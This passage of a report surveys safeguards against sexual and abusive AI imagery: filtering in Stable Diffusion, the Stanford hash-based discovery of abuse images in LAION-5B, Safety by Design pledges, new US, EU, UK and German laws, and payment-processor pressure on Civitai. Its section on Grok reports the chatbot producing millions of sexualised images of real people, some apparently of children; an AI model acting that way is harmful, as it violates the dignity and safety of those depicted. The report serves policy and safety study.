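Some users were also angry that they could no longer easily imitate Greg Rutkowski, a popular digital artist, and suspected that the company had removed artists from the data as well. Mostaque denied this and attributed the change to a new text encoder trained on a different dataset. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, thought it reasonable to assume that the company also wanted to avoid lawsuits over artists and celebrities. Mostaque did not answer when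 The Verge asked him about legal challenges.

Mostaque replied to the charge of censorship by comparing the model to a pizza base to which anyone could add their own ingredients, including nudity. This may have reassured some users, but it weakens the safety argument for the filter. Someone who adds adult content to a model that can already depict children restores the combination that Mostaque wanted to prevent, so the filter made misuse harder but didn't rule it out.

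Stable Diffusion 2.0's filter for sexual images also removed many ordinary pictures of people. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), Stability AI admitted that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made it harder for users to generate people. Version 2.1, released 13 days after 2.0, used a less aggressive setting that still removed adult content but discarded fewer harmless pictures. OpenAI had the same problem with strict filtering.

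*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) introduced a method for steering a model away from inappropriate content during generation. It also tested the filtered model, version 2, on the I2P prompts. Filtering alone reduced inappropriate images less than steering did on version 1.4, and combining the two worked best. The comparison slightly disadvantages the filter, because I2P covers seven kinds of harm and Stability AI had filtered for only one.

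### Abuse images in the training data

Mostaque's argument did not depend on the training data containing actual abuse images. A year later, however, a Stanford team reported finding many hundreds of known abuse images in LAION-5B, parts of which Stable Diffusion's developers had used for training (Thiel, 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*).

People who worked with the dataset had suspected this for some time. Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that nobody had measured the problem before, particularly because the law does not allow people to search for such images. The team worked around this restriction by leaving the viewing to others. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*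 explains that the researchers never looked at abuse content and relied mostly on hashes.

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes for known abuse images, which let a computer recognise a copy without anyone having to look at it. The team sent links from the dataset to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each image and checks it against such lists. PhotoDNA uses perceptual hashes, which can still match after small changes to a picture. The researchers also compared cryptographic hashes already stored in the dataset with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Cryptographic hashes match only if two files are identical.

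PhotoDNA accepted only about five requests a second by default, far too few to check billions of links, so the team began with the images that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be sexual. To find abuse images that were not yet on any list, the team also searched for related pictures and used a classifier from Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which has permission to examine such material, checked possible matches.

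The search found 3,226 suspected items, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The original number was almost certainly higher, since about 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked. Thiel guessed it was two to five times what the team had found.

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION (2023) described the removal as temporary. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist only a day before publication, and that an earlier private warning would have let it act sooner.

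Thiel pointed out that if LAION deleted only the links to abuse images, anyone could recover them by comparing the old and new versions of the dataset. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other links at the same time. It released the result, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024 (LAION, 2024). It had checked the dataset against more than 16 million hashes from child-protection organisations, plus some from Thiel, and removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported. A stricter version also leaves out most adult content, which meant removing about 176 million entries, or 3% of the original.

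LAION argued that 2,236 was an upper limit, since many of those links were probably dead, and used the figure to reject claims of many thousands. But the limit applies only to images that its partners had already catalogued, because matching hashes can't find an abuse image that nobody has reported. Thiel's higher guess also allowed for dead links and ambiguous pictures, so he and LAION were partly counting different things.

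By LAION's count, about one link in 2.6 million matched a suspected abuse image. The Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, concluded that these images probably had some influence on what models produced, and that repeated copies could reinforce the likeness of particular victims. But it did not claim that they drastically changed the output beyond what a model could already produce by combining "the concepts of sexual activity and children", which supports Mostaque's reasoning. The filter for adult content would probably have removed most of the abuse images too, because LAION's classifier had rated most of the known ones as very likely to be sexual.

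But earlier versions of Stable Diffusion remained available. Thiel wanted people to stop distributing models based on version 1.5 unless they had added safeguards, and estimated that there were probably thousands. The original 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, until 29 August 2024. Runway ML, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion, took it down that day. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked Runway only days earlier why the model was still public. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that it had not actively maintained.

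Removing the official copy did not affect copies people had already downloaded or models they had built from it. In a case study published by the Partnership on AI (2024) that November, Thorn described version 1.5 as a uniquely high risk because its training data had included abuse images and had mixed explicit images of adults with harmless images of children. Models built on version 1.5 and further trained on adult content were still the most popular tool for making abuse images in dark-web communities devoted to such images.

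### The Safety by Design commitments

In April 2024, before Re-LAION-5B came out, Thorn (2024) and All Tech Is Human, an organisation that promotes responsible technology, announced that a group of AI companies had committed to "Safety by Design" principles. The group included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. The principles aim to prevent AI-generated CSAM and other sexual harms against children, and cover how companies develop, release and maintain their models. Civitai also signed. Thiel had described it as hosting huge numbers of models adapted to produce explicit content, so companies could evidently sign without giving up lawful adult nudity.

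The commitments are loose. Companies could accept the principles alone or also a more detailed set of recommended measures. Meta (2024) promised to apply the principles "as appropriate". 404 Media called the effort a "woefully inadequate response" to the problem generative AI had created.

The signatories also agreed to report on their progress. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended reporting every three months, but Portnoff explains in one of Thorn's progress reports that only Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke (which joined in July 2024) agreed to this. The other eight, including Amazon, chose to report once a year. Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025) covers their first year, with sections on limiting access to harmful tools, investing in research and fighting CSAM on the companies' own platforms. Stability AI published its own report for the same period, covering its image, video, 3D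 and audio models.

In its October 2025 summary, *Safety by Design*, Thorn said that the first year had brought "real wins". The progress reports draw on the companies' own submissions, so they are better evidence of which measures a company has adopted than of how well those measures work.

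## How did the law reach the systems that make the images?

The Safety by Design commitments were voluntary, and the older laws on sexual images mostly punish people who make, share or keep them. Since 2025, lawmakers in several countries have begun to put duties on companies that host the images or supply the tools for making them. Researchers were already testing on nudity in 2023, so these laws cannot be why they started, but the laws give developers new reasons to care about the results.

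### The Take It Down Act

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, made it a U.S. federal crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images of identifiable people online. It covers real photographs and "digital forgeries", meaning altered or AI-generated images that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real picture of the person.

If the forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the person did not consent to its publication and that the publisher either meant to cause harm or caused it. The offence doesn't cover matters of public concern, or anything the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a child. CSAM is still covered by the older, much harsher laws.

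The Act does not make it an offence to create a forgery or supply the software. Its definition of an intimate image, borrowed from an earlier law, requires uncovered genitals or similar body parts, sexual fluids or sexually explicit conduct, so a fabricated picture of a colleague in a bikini would usually fall outside it.

The Act's other main part requires platforms to take such images down. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's summary, says this part covers websites and apps that provide a forum for user-generated content. Platforms had a year to prepare. Since 19 May 2026, they have had 48 hours after receiving a valid request to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". The Act protects platforms that remove a lawful image in good faith, so a platform that is in doubt is usually safest removing the image.

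The Act does not name a technical measure, but the National Law Review reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces the removal duty, has recommended hashing to stop removed images from reappearing. Hashing does not stop an image generator from making new ones.

The FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation. Shortly before the duty began, it wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the rules. Days later, it warned 12 providers of nudification tools that they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request the removal of images from their sites. A company could apparently fix that problem by adding a request form and honouring the requests, while continuing to sell the tool.

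In September 2026, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still invited complaints about platforms that had missed the 48-hour deadline. As of early December, the agency doesn't appear to have sued anyone over the removal duty.

Prosecutors have used the criminal part of the Act. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty*, James Strahler of Ohio is believed to be the first person convicted under it. He pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that he received 15 years in prison. Most of that sentence was presumably for the other crimes, because the Act's maximum penalties are low. Strahler had more than 100 AI models on his phone, but the Act did not make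 it an offence to supply them.

### Grok and the flood of bikini pictures

The Act's criminal provisions were already in force when users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking its chatbot Grok, made by his company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* dates the surge in sexualized images from 31 December 2025, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

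Most accounts call these images "sexualised" rather than nude, and the difference matters legally. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically refused to generate nudes but would put people from photographs in revealing clothes.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made over 11 days. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised and judged that 101 of those probably showed children. This suggests that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in that period, including about 23,000 of children. The figure for children is less certain because the sample had only 101 such images, so chance alone could move the estimate by about a fifth in either direction, and the AI may have misjudged ages.

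The New York Times made a separate estimate in an article that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) included in a hearing record. The newspaper used one AI model to find images of women and another to decide whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* puts the estimate at at least 41% of Grok's posts, or about 1.8 million images.

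The 3 million figure is an estimate of sexualized images, not of nude images or victims. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the Center's definition included people in underwear or swimwear and its researchers did not look at the prompts. They therefore couldn't tell altered photographs of real people from pictures of invented ones, or know whether anyone had consented.

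The Take It Down Act probably didn't apply to many of these images, because swimwear usually covers the body parts in the Act's definition. Even when an image qualified, it was hard to say who had broken the law. The Act punishes someone who knowingly publishes a forgery, but in many cases a user asked for the picture and Grok posted it.

The standard research tests, which count exposed body parts, would have missed much of this too.

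X responded on 9 January 2026 by limiting image editing to paying users. On 14 January it announced a worldwide block on edits that show real people in revealing clothing, and a block on newly generated images of the same kind in places where they are illegal. X's rule for edited photographs was thus broader than the federal definition of an intimate image.

Several governments demanded internal data or threatened to suspend X and Grok. The European Commission, California's attorney general and the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened investigations. In October, Ofcom (2026) published an update on its investigation.

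### Minnesota's law on nudification tools

On 7 May 2026, Minnesota enacted a law that closed part of the gap Congress had left. Officials can now fine technology companies that enable users to create AI-generated nude images of real people, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). Lawmakers passed the law by 197 votes to 1.

xAI sued on 27 July, a few days before the law was due to take effect. As MPR News (2026) reports, the company conceded that the state probably had a compelling interest in preventing people from making and distributing nudes of others without consent. But it argued that the law also punishes AI companies for helping users to create a large amount of protected speech. Its complaint included satirical pictures of Trump and Musk in scant clothing, which it said the law might prohibit.

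The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in its 2002 decision on virtual child abuse images, but those images depicted children who did not exist. Minnesota can reply that its law protects real people.

On 4 September, federal judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026), one of his reasons was that xAI had waited almost three months to sue, which suggested that it did not face irreparable harm. That reason doesn't concern free speech, so the constitutional question remains open. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the law had changed Grok in the state even before the ruling.

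### The European ban

The European Union now bans some AI systems because of the intimate images they can produce. Lawmakers added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package meant mainly to simplify the Act. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

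Articles 5(1)(ba) and 5(1)(bb) prohibit "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of two kinds of AI system. The first kind generates or alters realistic material showing "an identifiable natural person's intimate parts", or such a person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. The second generates or alters CSAM, which Article 5(1)(bb) describes as "material or performance" within the meaning of a 2011 directive.

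Read literally, those words could ban almost any capable image generator, so another paragraph narrows them. A provider, meaning a company that develops a system and offers it in the EU, breaks the rule if it intends the system to produce the forbidden material, or if that material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

The rule for use is narrower, applying only to those who use a system to make such material. The AI Act's definition of a "deployer" also excludes people acting for personal, non-professional reasons, so a teenager who nudifies a classmate would normally face national criminal law rather than a fine under the Act.

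The article can be criticised for not defining "reasonable and adequate", since it sets no acceptable failure rate and names no test that a provider could run. The regulation's preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding in itself, gives some detail. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material, or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. Its examples include data cleaning, training a model to refuse, checks on prompts, classifiers, filters and systems for detecting abuse.

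The EU names technical measures only as examples, which makes sense because a fixed list would soon go out of date. But a company still has to guess how many failures a regulator would tolerate, and a small company can't easily afford a wrong guess.

The reference to the state of the art may also give published research some legal weight, because a regulator could compare a company's safeguards with the best available methods. Concept suppression is not on the list by name, but the list is open-ended. The usual nudity tests would match the ban only partly, because they don't measure identity or consent.

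The rules are hardest to apply to open-weight models. Under the foreseeability test, a provider isn't responsible for results that require "significant technical modification" of its system. Training a model further on pornography might well count as significant, but switching off an output filter might not. If switching off a filter doesn't count, a provider that releases an open-weight model would need safeguards in the training data or the weights. The preamble allows regulators to consider how a provider released its system, including as open source, when they decide which later corrections are reasonable.

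The ban does not cover most lawful adult nudity. It excludes cartoonish bodies, medical uses with consent, and nude images of unidentifiable people. A company may offer a system for making intimate images of real people if it has a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent.

The ban also excludes partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts, so a system that showed real people in nothing more revealing than ordinary swimwear could remain legal. Exposed buttocks count as intimate parts, however, so the ban would probably cover some of Grok's more revealing pictures. The exclusion is surprising in a law that followed the Grok episode by only a few months, but a broader rule would have been harder to keep from covering fashion pictures, satire and online fitting rooms.

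Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that national market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers. But the regulation gives the European Commission the enforcement powers over AI systems built into very large online platforms, a category that would probably include Grok on X.

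Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the ban, pointed out that victims previously had to seek a remedy after discovering an image. "Now we are stopping it at source," he said in a statement that Kitson quotes. The ban is only days old, so nobody can yet tell how strictly regulators will enforce it.

### British offences for tools

The UK government chose to criminalise the tools themselves. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed up to five years in prison for making, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to create CSAM. In December 2025 ministers announced that they would also ban nudification tools, and in January 2026, during the Grok episode, they said they would use the same bill to do it. Parliament had not yet passed the bill, so prosecutors could not use either offence against anyone involved.

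The CSAM offence concerns tools built or adapted for a forbidden purpose, and ministers described the nudification offence in similar terms. Neither would clearly apply to a general-purpose image generator that users misuse. Unlike the EU ban, the proposals therefore did not specify what safeguards ordinary developers should build, and they named no technical measure. The government separately proposed a defence for authorised testing.

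Platforms have their own duties under the Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces. In September 2026, Ofcom warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

### When a provider is liable in Germany

A developer can also face criminal liability under general laws that are not specific to AI. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026), in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, examined when this could happen in Germany. In their first scenario, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose model and uses it to make realistic CSAM. They then varied details such as whether the model runs online and what its developer intended it for. Two cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars analysed the scenarios separately and then resolved their differences.

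They concluded that the user is the main offender, but that the person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting. In a company, that person would normally be its legal representative, because German criminal law applies only to individuals. Prosecutors would have to prove intent, not just carelessness, but a developer's knowing acceptance of the risk of abuse could count as intent.

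A developer's safeguards are evidence about that state of mind. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues think a conviction is unlikely if state-of-the-art moderation has reduced the risk to a tolerable level. Missing or outdated moderation could suggest that the developer accepted the risk. German law does not prescribe a particular technique, but the paper recommends clean training data, training against harmful requests, adversarial testing and continued monitoring.

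A hosted service's safeguards must be up to date whenever a user makes a request, while a downloadable model's must be up to date whenever someone downloads it, even if it was published long before. A researcher who posts a model and never updates it could therefore face greater legal risk as better safeguards appear. The paper advises developers to host models instead of releasing them. Developers who release them anyway have a reason to build protections into the weights, so that the protections remain after the download.

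The analysis also gives developers a reason to avoid lawful adult nudity. Designing a model to generate nudity can help prosecutors prove intent if other circumstances point to misuse, though it does not by itself make the developer liable. A cautious developer might therefore suppress all nudity, even though only a small part of it is illegal.

Some common precautions offer little legal protection. German prosecutors can pursue CSAM offences committed abroad by foreigners, so hosting the model outside Germany does not put its developer beyond their reach. Terms of use that forbid CSAM do not provide immunity either, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues think prosecutors could use them to show that the developer foresaw and accepted the risk. Forbidding CSAM does show that the developer thought about the risk, but it seems weak evidence that the developer accepted it.

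If someone else modifies the model, liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last. The original developer is further removed from the crime but may still be liable.

No court has tested this analysis, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no pending criminal case against a provider of generative AI. They point to a precedent from the early internet. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because customers had used the service to access CSAM. A higher court overturned the conviction, but legislation did not settle the question of providers' liability until 2007.

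### Are there similar duties for violence and hate?

The new rules for image generators have no close equivalent for violence or hate. The Take It Down Act and Minnesota's law cover only intimate images, and the First Amendment would make similar rules for gore or racist posters very hard to defend. The bans the EU added in 2026 cover only intimate material and CSAM. The AI Act does not ban an image generator for being able to depict a massacre, though it does require providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which could include some hateful output.

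The difference is smaller for platforms. In the UK, the Online Safety Act covers illegal hate and terrorist content as well as intimate images. X has sent Ofcom its first quarterly report on how it responds when users report suspected hate and terrorist content. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom still had serious concerns in October, although X was moderating content faster. X's reports to Ofcom cover posts on the platform, whether made by people or AI, and do not measure what Grok can generate.

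Germany's general rules on aiding and abetting cover many intentional crimes, so a developer could in principle also be liable for helping someone make images for distribution that show Nazi symbols or glorify violence. This would be harder to prove than in a CSAM case, because making such images purely for private use is generally legal in Germany. Prosecutors would have to show that the developer also accepted the risk that the user would distribute them.

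Mojica-Hanke and colleagues write that German youth-protection law might require providers to prevent their models from generating extreme violence and lawful pornography as well as CSAM. This would depend on whether releasing a model to the public counts as making its potential output available to minors, which they leave open.

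## What did payment firms, app stores and model hosts demand?

A company can obey every law on sexual images and still lose the means to sell them. Most image generators depend on other companies to process card payments, distribute phone apps, rent out computing power and host models. Those companies can set terms stricter than the law because the First Amendment limits only governments.

### How card rules reach a website

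A website that takes cards usually deals with an acquirer, a bank that collects card payments for merchants, rather than directly with Mastercard or Visa. It often does so through a payment processor. Mastercard holds the acquirer responsible when a merchant breaks the network's rules (Mastercard, 2025).

Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) lets Mastercard charge an acquirer $200,000 for each merchant whose sales are illegal or "brand-damaging". Mastercard decides what damages its brand. The charge can instead be $2,500 a day if the acquirer shows that the problem began less than 80 days before Mastercard raised it. An acquirer earns only a small fee on each sale, so a small website with doubtful content is probably not worth the risk.

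Acquirers must also register online sellers of adult content and certify that the sellers meet a long list of conditions. If users upload or generate the content, the site must check their government identification. The users must keep written consent from everyone depicted and verify that each person is an adult, and the site must review every upload before publishing it. The site must also resolve complaints within seven business days and send the acquirer a monthly report on flagged material. These conditions make sense for photographs, but the manual has no separate rule for images of invented people, who can't give written consent.

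Visa's rules now put AI-generated adult content in the same high-risk category as other adult content, according to Feebeck (2026) in *What You Need to Know about VIRP Updates*. Feebeck's employer, LegitScript, which monitors merchants for payment companies, flags fictional depictions of bestiality and non-consensual sex, so even a lawful drawing can get a merchant flagged. According to Segpay's *Visa's VIRP Puts Merchants in the Spotlight*, Visa raised its registration fee for high-risk merchants from $500 to $950 and added a fee of ten cents plus 0.1% to each US transaction.

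Enforcement has been uneven. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non Consensual Porn* reports that the payment processor Stripe did business with the AI image sites Mage and Civitai, although its policy excluded all "adult content and services".

### How Civitai lost its card payments

Civitai is a popular site for sharing AI image models. It also runs some of those models on rented servers, and users pay for pictures with an on-site currency called Buzz.

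Civitai's first serious dispute was with a cloud provider. In December 2023, 404 Media reported that executives at OctoML, which ran Civitai's image generator, had said some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes what followed. OctoML added a filter that refused even the prompt "woman nude", then ended the relationship. Civitai began automatically steering prompts with mature themes away from depicting children, and blocked prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. The concern was children and real people, but for a time OctoML's filter also stopped users from making lawful nudes of invented adults.

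The payment dispute began in January 2025. Civitai (2025) later wrote that payment processors had told it to remove all NSFW content or lose the ability to take payments. That spring, Civitai tried a compromise. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the site banned depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis, guns pointed at people and fetishes involving bodily excretions. It also made content showing real people harder to find and stopped creators from earning money from it.

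The compromise failed, and on 20 May 2025 Civitai announced in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* that its payment processor would stop serving it in three days. The processor stopped on 22 May, a day early. Civitai said some payment companies consider generative AI platforms high-risk, especially those that allow mature content from users, "even when it's legal and moderated". It blamed this policy, "not anything users did".

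The second part of Civitai's account is hard to accept. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) recounts reporting since 2023 on how people used models from the site to make non-consensual intimate imagery elsewhere. Civitai had always banned such images on its own pages, but it hosted many models designed to reproduce real people's faces, including those of private individuals.

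On 22 May Civitai banned all those models, along with any image of a real person. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) describes the ban as a condition of further talks with specialist payment companies. It also cites the Take It Down Act, signed three days earlier, and the EU's AI Act, so the law had some influence too. But the ban went much further than the Take It Down Act, covering innocent portraits and even fan art of Indiana Jones, because the character has Harrison Ford's face.

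The number of people buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. In October 2025 Civitai turned Civitai Green, previously a filtered view of the site, into a separate safe-for-work platform that took cards through Stripe. The main site kept its adult content, but users could no longer make it with free Buzz. According to Sogni's *Civitai alternative* (2026), a competitor's marketing page, Civitai moved its mature content to another web address in April 2026 and accepts only cryptocurrency there.

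Other sites came under similar pressure. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, a similar site, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models. But users uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

### How the rules treat violence and hate

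Mastercard's registration scheme covers gambling, tobacco, cryptocurrency and several other trades, but it has no category for violent or hateful content. A seller of gory pictures faces only the general ban on illegal or brand-damaging sales. *Mastercard Denies Pressuring Steam To Censor 'NSFW' Games* quotes this ban, Rule 5.12.7, which extends to images that are "patently offensive" and lack "serious artistic value". The wording resembles the Supreme Court's obscenity test, but Mastercard itself makes the judgment. The rule's examples include non-consensual sex and the sexual exploitation of a minor, but also "nonconsensual mutilation of a person".

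Some processors are stricter about violence than Mastercard. Segpay's *Prohibited Content* bans any depiction of death, including executions, autopsies and suicide. It also bans any content that promotes hostility toward people because of characteristics such as race or religion. Both bans apply to AI-generated images. A merchant that uses Segpay therefore couldn't sell a picture of a historical execution, although the picture would be legal almost everywhere.

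The app stores treat sexual, violent and discriminatory content more evenly. Apple's review guidelines prohibit pornography, which they define by its erotic purpose. They also prohibit realistic portrayals of people or animals being killed, maimed, tortured or abused, and discriminatory content about groups such as religions and races. Google Play has similar bans, with exceptions for nudity in education and art and for fictional violence in games. Google also makes developers of generative AI apps responsible for preventing output that breaks its rules.

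Hugging Face allows lawful adult content if uploaders label it, but it bans sexual content that involves minors or was made without the consent of the people shown.

| Rules | Sexual content | Violence | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastercard | registration, identity checks, consent records, review before publication | general ban, with mutilation as an example | general ban only |
| Segpay | bans on obscenity and specific fetishes | no depictions of death | no promotion of hostility toward listed groups |
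| Apple | no pornography, defined by purpose | no realistic killing, torture or abuse | no discriminatory content about listed groups |
| Google Play | no pornography, with exceptions for education and art | no graphic realistic violence | no incitement of hatred against listed groups |
| Hugging Face | adult content allowed if labelled; none involving minors or made without consent | no promotion of violence | no hate speech |

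Stability AI moved in the opposite direction from Hugging Face. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) reports that from 31 July 2025 Stability AI prohibited sexually explicit content made with its models. Civitai removed nearly 6,000 images and stopped running Stability AI's newer models on its own service. The change did not affect SDXL or Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model that most worried child-safety organisations. This was presumably because the developers of both models had released them under older licences, which forbid harassment, discrimination and the exploitation of minors but do not ban adult nudity or gore.

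Companies can write detailed rules about violence. Adobe, the software company, defines it as threatened or actual physical force that causes, or is very likely to cause, injury, death or psychological harm. Adobe grades depictions from mild to graphic, depending on whether they show the violent moment and the resulting injury. Mastercard's rules are more detailed about sex than about violence, probably because its executives saw more legal and reputational risk in sexual content rather than because violence was too hard to define.

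### Companies that chose to allow adult content

Some large AI companies have tried to loosen their rules. In August 2025 xAI launched an image and video tool, Grok Imagine, with a "spicy" setting that allowed partial nudity. Even after the outcry over Grok's pictures of real people, Musk said Grok should be able to show fictional adults naked from the waist up. He compared this to what viewers can see in R-rated films on Apple TV.

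Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow written erotica for verified adults from December. OpenAI postponed the launch, then shelved the plan in March 2026 without setting a new date.

A payment acquirer would presumably lose far more by dropping OpenAI or X than by dropping Civitai, so large companies have more room to bargain. In January 2026 three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but both apps stayed available.

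### The free-expression objection

In August 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a coalition that included sex workers' groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Mastercard. The ACLU's *MasterCard Inc. Complaint* (2023) argues that the adult-content rules Mastercard introduced in 2021 are an unfair business practice that causes sex workers substantial harm with no demonstrable benefit. The groups relied on consumer law because they couldn't bring a First Amendment claim against a private company.

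The ACLU's *How Mastercard is Endangering Sex Workers* objects especially to Mastercard's requirements that adult sites approve content before it is published, ban certain search terms, and keep records of performers' age and identity. It argues that these rules restrict speech and deprive people of their livelihoods without making the sites safer.

The rules can also affect lawful art. 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries* reports that Fansly, where many creators sell adult material, effectively banned furry content, which features animals with human characteristics. Fansly said payment processors had classified some of it as simulated bestiality. If a cautious company uses a filter as broad as OctoML's, it could also block sex education material, since an anatomical illustration may look much like a nude.

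The card companies reply that their concern is crime. Mastercard's 2021 announcement, *Protecting our network, protecting you*, said the company wanted to keep "unauthorised and illegal adult content" off its network. Visa's *Combatting illegal activity* says the company demands extra safeguards for adult content because, although legal, it is more likely to involve illegal activity. Visa adds that it processes legal transactions and does not moderate what merchants sell.

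This is a good defence of the consent and age checks, which address serious harm to real people, but a weaker one of Mastercard's brand-damage rule, which can cover lawful images. In 2025 the game store Steam removed some adult games after pressure from payment processors. Mastercard said in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that "we allow all lawful purchases on our network". But Valve, which owns Steam, said processors had rejected its policy of selling legal games and had specifically cited Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7. Both accounts can be true, because Mastercard writes a vague rule with a large penalty and cautious processors apply it without waiting for Mastercard to object.

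### Did any of this influence researchers?

The best-documented case of a company adopting research is in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024), which describes Civitai's use of semi-permeable membranes, a concept suppression method published that year. Each membrane is a small add-on trained to suppress one concept. Civitai reported training several membranes and merging them to prevent CSAM and what it called "toxic mature content".

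Civitai used the method only on models it ran itself, so the method did not protect models people downloaded. Civitai also had not treated every version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its site. It said it adopted the method because of its child-safety commitments, and it did so before the payment processors' ultimatum.

Payment companies did influence Civitai's own engineers. In April 2025, Civitai added several categories to its image classifier to meet payment processors' needs.

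There is much less evidence that such rules led researchers to test on nudity. The timing fits, since Mastercard tightened its adult-content rules in 2021, two years before concept suppression became a field. Companies worried about losing card payments would have had a reason to want better nudity suppression. But this is an inference from incentives, and *AEGIS*, for example, cited precedent as its reason for testing on nudity.

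The rules also match poorly with what researchers test. Payment companies' rules mainly concern consent, age and particular fetishes, which the usual nudity tests don't measure. Civitai's rule about guns depends on whether someone is pointing one at a person, which the gun test in *Beyond Text Prompts* doesn't check. Company rules did influence one important benchmark, I2P, which took its categories from OpenAI's content policy, but those categories went well beyond sex.

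## How did the benchmarks come to measure nudity?

I2P covers seven kinds of harm, but most papers that use it report a score for only one, sexual content. Researchers released the prompts in November 2022, and by the end of 2023 an influential paper on suppressing unwanted content had used them mainly to count exposed body parts in generated images. It counted these with a nudity detector that a software developer had built several years earlier for a different purpose.

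### A tool for censoring pictures

Praneeth Bedapudi released NudeNet in 2019. In a launch note in Product Hunt's *Do you use NudeNet?*, Bedapudi described spending two months collecting images for two tasks: deciding whether a picture contained nudity, and finding the exposed body parts so that software could cover them.

An early version of *NudeNet* could detect six types of exposed body parts: bellies, buttocks, female and male breasts, and female and male genitals. It could also return a censored copy of the picture. A tool like this suits a website that wants to screen its users' photographs. The tool's documentation doesn't mention image generators.

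Members of an online community labelled 12,000 images to train the first NudeNet detector. For version 2, the training set grew to 160,000 images, all labelled by software, according to notAI-tech's *NudeNet* documentation. Automatic labelling made the larger set practical, but any mistakes in the labels could have passed into the detector. Version 2 recognises 16 classes, including faces and covered body parts.

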